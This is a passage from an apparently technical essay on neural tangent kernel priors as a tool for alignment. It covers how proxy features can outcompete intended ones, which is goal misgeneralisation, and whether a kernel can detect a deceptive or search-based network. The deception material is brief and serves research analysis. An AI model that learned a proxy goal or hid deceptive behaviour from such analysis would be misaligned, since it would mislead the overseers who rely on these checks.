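In the two-feature example, the proxy is twice as large as the intended feature. Given the label +1 on (2, 1), the prior's prediction for the conflicting input (−2, 1) is a Gaussian with mean −0.6 and variance 3.2, so the most probable output is still −0.6. But if we compare only the two candidate labels, −1 is just 1.45 times as probable as +1. The prior's preference for the proxy is therefore weak, even though regression trained from zero outputs −0.6 every time.

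Some of the post's checks failed. In a follow-up comment, one of its writers reports that, for a network trained on five points, the calculation gave about 3 as the most probable label at a test input where the network's curve had only a small bump. At another input, it favoured a label on the wrong side of the curve. For a Gaussian prior, the most probable label is the kernel regression prediction, so the mismatch suggests that either the calculation contains a mistake or the network is far from the kernel limit.

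The post concludes that we can so far learn little about alignment from the precise prior, because nobody knows how to express a question such as "is this network deceptive?" in terms of eigenfunctions. In its demonstration the eigenfunctions were mostly sine waves, but that obstacle comes from using inputs evenly spaced along one dimension. If shifting the inputs leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, the matrix has the same eigenvectors as the shift, which are sine waves. CoinRun's images would have different eigenfunctions.

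A deeper obstacle is that the prior is over functions from inputs to outputs. If someone could list situations in which a deceptive system would behave differently from an honest one and specify both sets of outputs, the kernel would give the relative probability of the two sets. The post suggests similar comparisons, such as whether a lion in the snow counts as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass. But another of its goals is to show that a network is unlikely to learn an algorithm from some class, such as bounded tree search. Different algorithms can compute the same function, and a fixed-feature model always uses the same algorithm, a weighted sum of its features. The kernel therefore cannot distinguish a network that searches from one that has memorised what a search would output.

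### Is a correct prior enough?

In the comments, a reader objected that the tangent kernel cannot explain feature learning or transfer between tasks. One of the writers replied that a good theory may not need to explain these. Bayesian learning multiplies a prior by a likelihood, with no step that corresponds to feature learning. If some prior reproduced the way networks generalise, it would be a useful theory even if it did not describe individual neurons. Networks might just have a slightly better prior than the tangent kernel.

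The reader answered that real networks contain neurons that detect curves or dogs' noses, that these neurons have to change during training, and that pretraining would not help otherwise. If so, any prior that matched real networks would probably explain feature learning, at least implicitly.

The diagonal linear network supports the writer's general point. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a penalty on the coefficients completely describes its final function, with no reference to how the features changed. When the initial weights are small, however, the penalty is close to the L1 norm, which no kernel has. The right prior exists in this case, but it isn't Gaussian, and they found it by analysing how the features change. "Slightly better" also understates the difference in Vyas and colleagues' image experiments, where the network's advantage over its initial kernel grew with the amount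 of data.

A prior over functions is not enough when training has several stages. In the diagonal network, two pretrained models can compute the same function and still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data, because their layers are balanced differently. Bayesian updating also gives the same result whatever the order of the data, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training. A prior over the network's whole internal state might rescue the approach, but it would amount to a theory of the network's features. The writer's position is reasonable for a single training run on fixed data, but the reader's is stronger for a model that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

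### Wide networks as averages of weak features

Another alignment argument is based on a hypothetical network whose last hidden layer contains every kind of feature, including a few that compute the right answer. According to the argument, an infinitely wide network would generalise poorly because training would spread its weight over a huge number of mediocre features instead of relying on those few.

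Suppose there are n training examples with labels ±1, listed in a vector y. A fraction p of the features match every label, and the rest are coin flips. With very many features, the kernel matrix divided by the number of features is close to

p yyᵀ + (1 − p) I,

because coin flips on different examples are uncorrelated. The label vector y is an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue pn + 1 − p. The perfect features therefore contribute a share of

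pn / (pn + 1 − p)

to the fit, and the coin flips contribute the rest. The perfect features dominate if pn is greater than 1 − p, which for small p means that their frequency must exceed one over the number of examples. This is the learned fraction Pλ/(Pλ + κ) again, with p as the eigenvalue and the coin flips acting as a ridge.

If a feature that takes C bits to describe has a frequency of 2⁻ᶜ, the threshold becomes n > 2ᶜ. Learning a 40-bit feature would take about a trillion examples. An ideal learner that looked for a single short program would need a number of examples proportional to C. The exponential growth in examples depends on the assumed rule linking frequency to description length.

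Even below the threshold, the output can have the right sign, though it may be much too small. On a new input the coin flips average to zero, so with n = 1,000 and p = 1/10,000 the output is 0.09 times the correct answer.

The result is more worrying if a proxy also matches every training label. Let the proxy's features have frequency q. On an input where the two rules conflict, the output is

(p − q)n / ((p + q)n + 1 − p − q)

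times the intended answer. With p = 1/10,000 and q = 1/1,000, this is −0.43 for 1,000 examples and approaches −0.82 as n grows. More data of the same kind makes the model more confident in the wrong rule. The toy model therefore gives a stronger warning about goal misgeneralisation than about the amount of data needed.

### Does only the last layer train?

The argument rests on the assumption that in an infinitely wide network with the default initialisation, the early layers' gradients are negligible, so training changes only the last layer. We can check this with a network that has d inputs of size about 1, two hidden layers of width m and the default initialisation, where each weight's variance is one over the number of inputs to its layer. A layer's contribution to the tangent kernel is its number of weights times their typical squared gradient.

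| Layer of weights | Number of weights | Typical squared gradient | Contribution to the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden | md | 1/m | d |
| First to second hidden | m² | 1/m | m |
| Second hidden to output | m | 1 | m |

The premise holds for the first layer of weights, whose contribution becomes negligible as m grows, so it holds for a network with one hidden layer. It fails for the middle layer, where each gradient is smaller than in the last layer but there are m times as many of them. Every layer contributes in the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, so *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* builds its kernel from the gradients of all the parameters.

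With the premise corrected, the relevant features are the network's gradients instead of its last-layer activations, and a rule's eigenvalue relative to the others replaces its frequency. The shares still follow the same formula because the features remain fixed. Infinite width alone doesn't guarantee fixed features, since Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation gives infinitely wide networks that learn features.

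### What survives when features change

The lower bound of ¾L_T² on the student's error fails most easily, because it requires the student to start from zero. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments were pretrained. If the student starts at a function f₀, training moves each of its coefficients part of the way from its value in f₀ to its value in the teacher. A student whose f₀ is already close to the target can stop training almost immediately and have almost no error, even if its features never change.

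The claim that a student copies mistakes in patterns it learns quickly still holds in a modified form, because feature learning changes which patterns those are. In the quadratic model of George and colleagues, a coefficient in the rich regime grows at a rate that depends on how strongly the labels contain it. If the teacher's output is 0.9 times the target plus 0.3 times an equally easy cue, and both of the student's coefficients start at 0.001, the one on the target grows about three times as fast at first. At the best stopping time, the student's error is about 0.013, whereas the lazy student could not improve on 0.1. A feature-learning student may therefore filter out a consistent bias if the teacher follows the intended rule more strongly than the cue. If the teacher follows the cue more strongly, the student learns the cue first. Choosing when to stop also requires some trustworthy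 labels, and this calculation treats the two patterns as independent, so it is only a reason to test the idea in real networks.

The exponential data requirement in the averaging argument does not survive. Suppose a diagonal linear network with extremely small initial weights re-weights the same collection of features, so that it finds the fit with the smallest L1 norm. One perfect feature fits the labels with a norm of 1. For any other fit with weights wᵢ on features fᵢ,

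n = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ·y) ≤ n Σ |wᵢ|,

and the norm exceeds 1 if the fit uses any feature that gets some examples right and others wrong. A single perfect feature among 2⁴⁰ therefore wins as soon as no coin-flip feature matches all the labels, or their exact opposites, by chance. With 60 examples, the chance of such a match is about two in a million. The kernel would need about a trillion examples.

A common proxy still has an advantage in this network. Proxy features that match every label have the same L1 norm as the intended features, and weights that start equal grow equally. The two rules then contribute to the fit in proportion to their numbers of features, p to q, the same ratio as in the kernel.
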